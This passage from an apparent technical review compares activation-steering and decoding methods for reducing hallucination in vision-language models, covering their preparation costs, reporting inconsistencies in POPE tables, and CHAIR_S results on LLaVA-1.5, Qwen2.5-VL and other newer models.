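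The POPE tables also appear to contain mistakes. The TLVS paper labels its scores as accuracy, but its scores for contrastive decoding are identical to the F1 scores in two other papers. The MESA paper gives unedited LLaVA-1.5 an accuracy of 85.5% and an F1 score of 88.8% on the random split. On a balanced test, the highest possible F1 score at that accuracy is 87.4%.

The safest comparison is therefore between methods that one group ran under the same conditions, preferably a group that developed none of them.

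### What an edit costs

Most edits add little computation to each answer, but they differ in how much preparation they need:

| Method | Data | Preparation | Passes per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | None | None | 2 |
| VTI | 50 photographs with true and false captions | Compute vectors, tune two strengths | 1 |
| REVIS | 100 photographs with true and false captions, 100 with yes/no questions | Compute vectors, choose a layer and threshold | 1 |
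| Cluster vectors | Questions with right and wrong answers | Compute vectors, tune two strengths and the number of heads | 1 |
| MESA | Photographs without labels | Train a small network, tune the strength | 1 |
| TLVS | Answers corrected by people | Train the vectors, calibrate the gate | 2 |

In practice, all of these methods except contrastive decoding need downloadable weights, and MESA and TLVS also need enough memory to compute gradients through the model.

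Huang distinguishes four levels of preparation: using existing components directly, estimating statistics from examples, training an extra part such as a probe, and updating the model itself. VTI belongs to the second level, and Inference-Time Intervention belongs to the third because it trains probes to select attention heads.

Tuning an intervention may take more work than collecting labelled data for it. Yin and colleagues got nearly the same results with a quarter of their data, losing 5 points on MME's colour section and about one point on MMVP, a test of fine visual differences. But their search for settings covers 11 values for each of two strengths and 6 for the number of heads, or 726 combinations if they tried them all. VTI's grid has 100 combinations. Each new model may need another search.

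Choosing a layer takes less trial and error with REVIS. Wu and colleagues run the model on yes/no questions and check the layers from last to first. They choose the first one they reach where the states for wrong answers point further away from the visual vector, on average, than those for right answers. They set the threshold for editing at a percentile of the values for right answers, but the best percentile depends on the model, so it still needs some tuning.

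When people have already corrected many answers, training the model on those corrections is a realistic alternative to editing its hidden states. On LLaVA-1.5, TLVS lowered CHAIR_S to 31.2%, while preference training on the same corrections lowered it only to 43.2%. But TLVS takes twice as long to run as the trained model, which runs at normal speed.

### Results on newer models

Three methods have CHAIR_S results for both LLaVA-1.5 and models from 2025:

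| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Other 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLVS | 46.0 → 31.2 | 24.0 → 12.0 | – |
| REVIS | 54 → 30 | 31 → 25 | Qwen3-VL: 45 → 43 |
| Cluster vectors | 51.0 → 30.8 | 47.4 → 43.2 | InternVL3: 28.4 → 26.4 |

REVIS and the cluster vectors removed 40 to 44% of the faulty captions on LLaVA-1.5 but only 4 to 19% on the newer models, and the two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. TLVS, however, achieved a larger relative reduction on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. Comparisons between the rows are unreliable because the three unedited scores for Qwen2.5-VL differ by up to 23 points, more than any of the improvements.

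Yes/no questions leave less to correct. Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score for existence on AMBER was already 97.3, and TLVS did not change it. The model's F1 score for attributes fell from 83.8 to 82.7, while its accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 55.5% to 63.2%. Newer models can therefore still benefit, but perhaps not on the benchmarks that developers use most.

One reason an edit may transfer badly to a more accurate model is that there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to break. If edit B had the same repair and harm rates on a model with 950 right answers out of 1,000, it would repair about 37 answers and harm about 89, lowering accuracy by about 5 points. Edit A would lower it by more than a point. The rates will probably differ on a new model, but an edit has to become much more selective as models improve.

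Few results exist yet for models released in 2026. In one test, Ma and colleagues applied VTI to Qwen3.5-9B, and its captions became much longer but covered fewer of the objects in the image. Most of the newer models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the edits would work on much larger ones.
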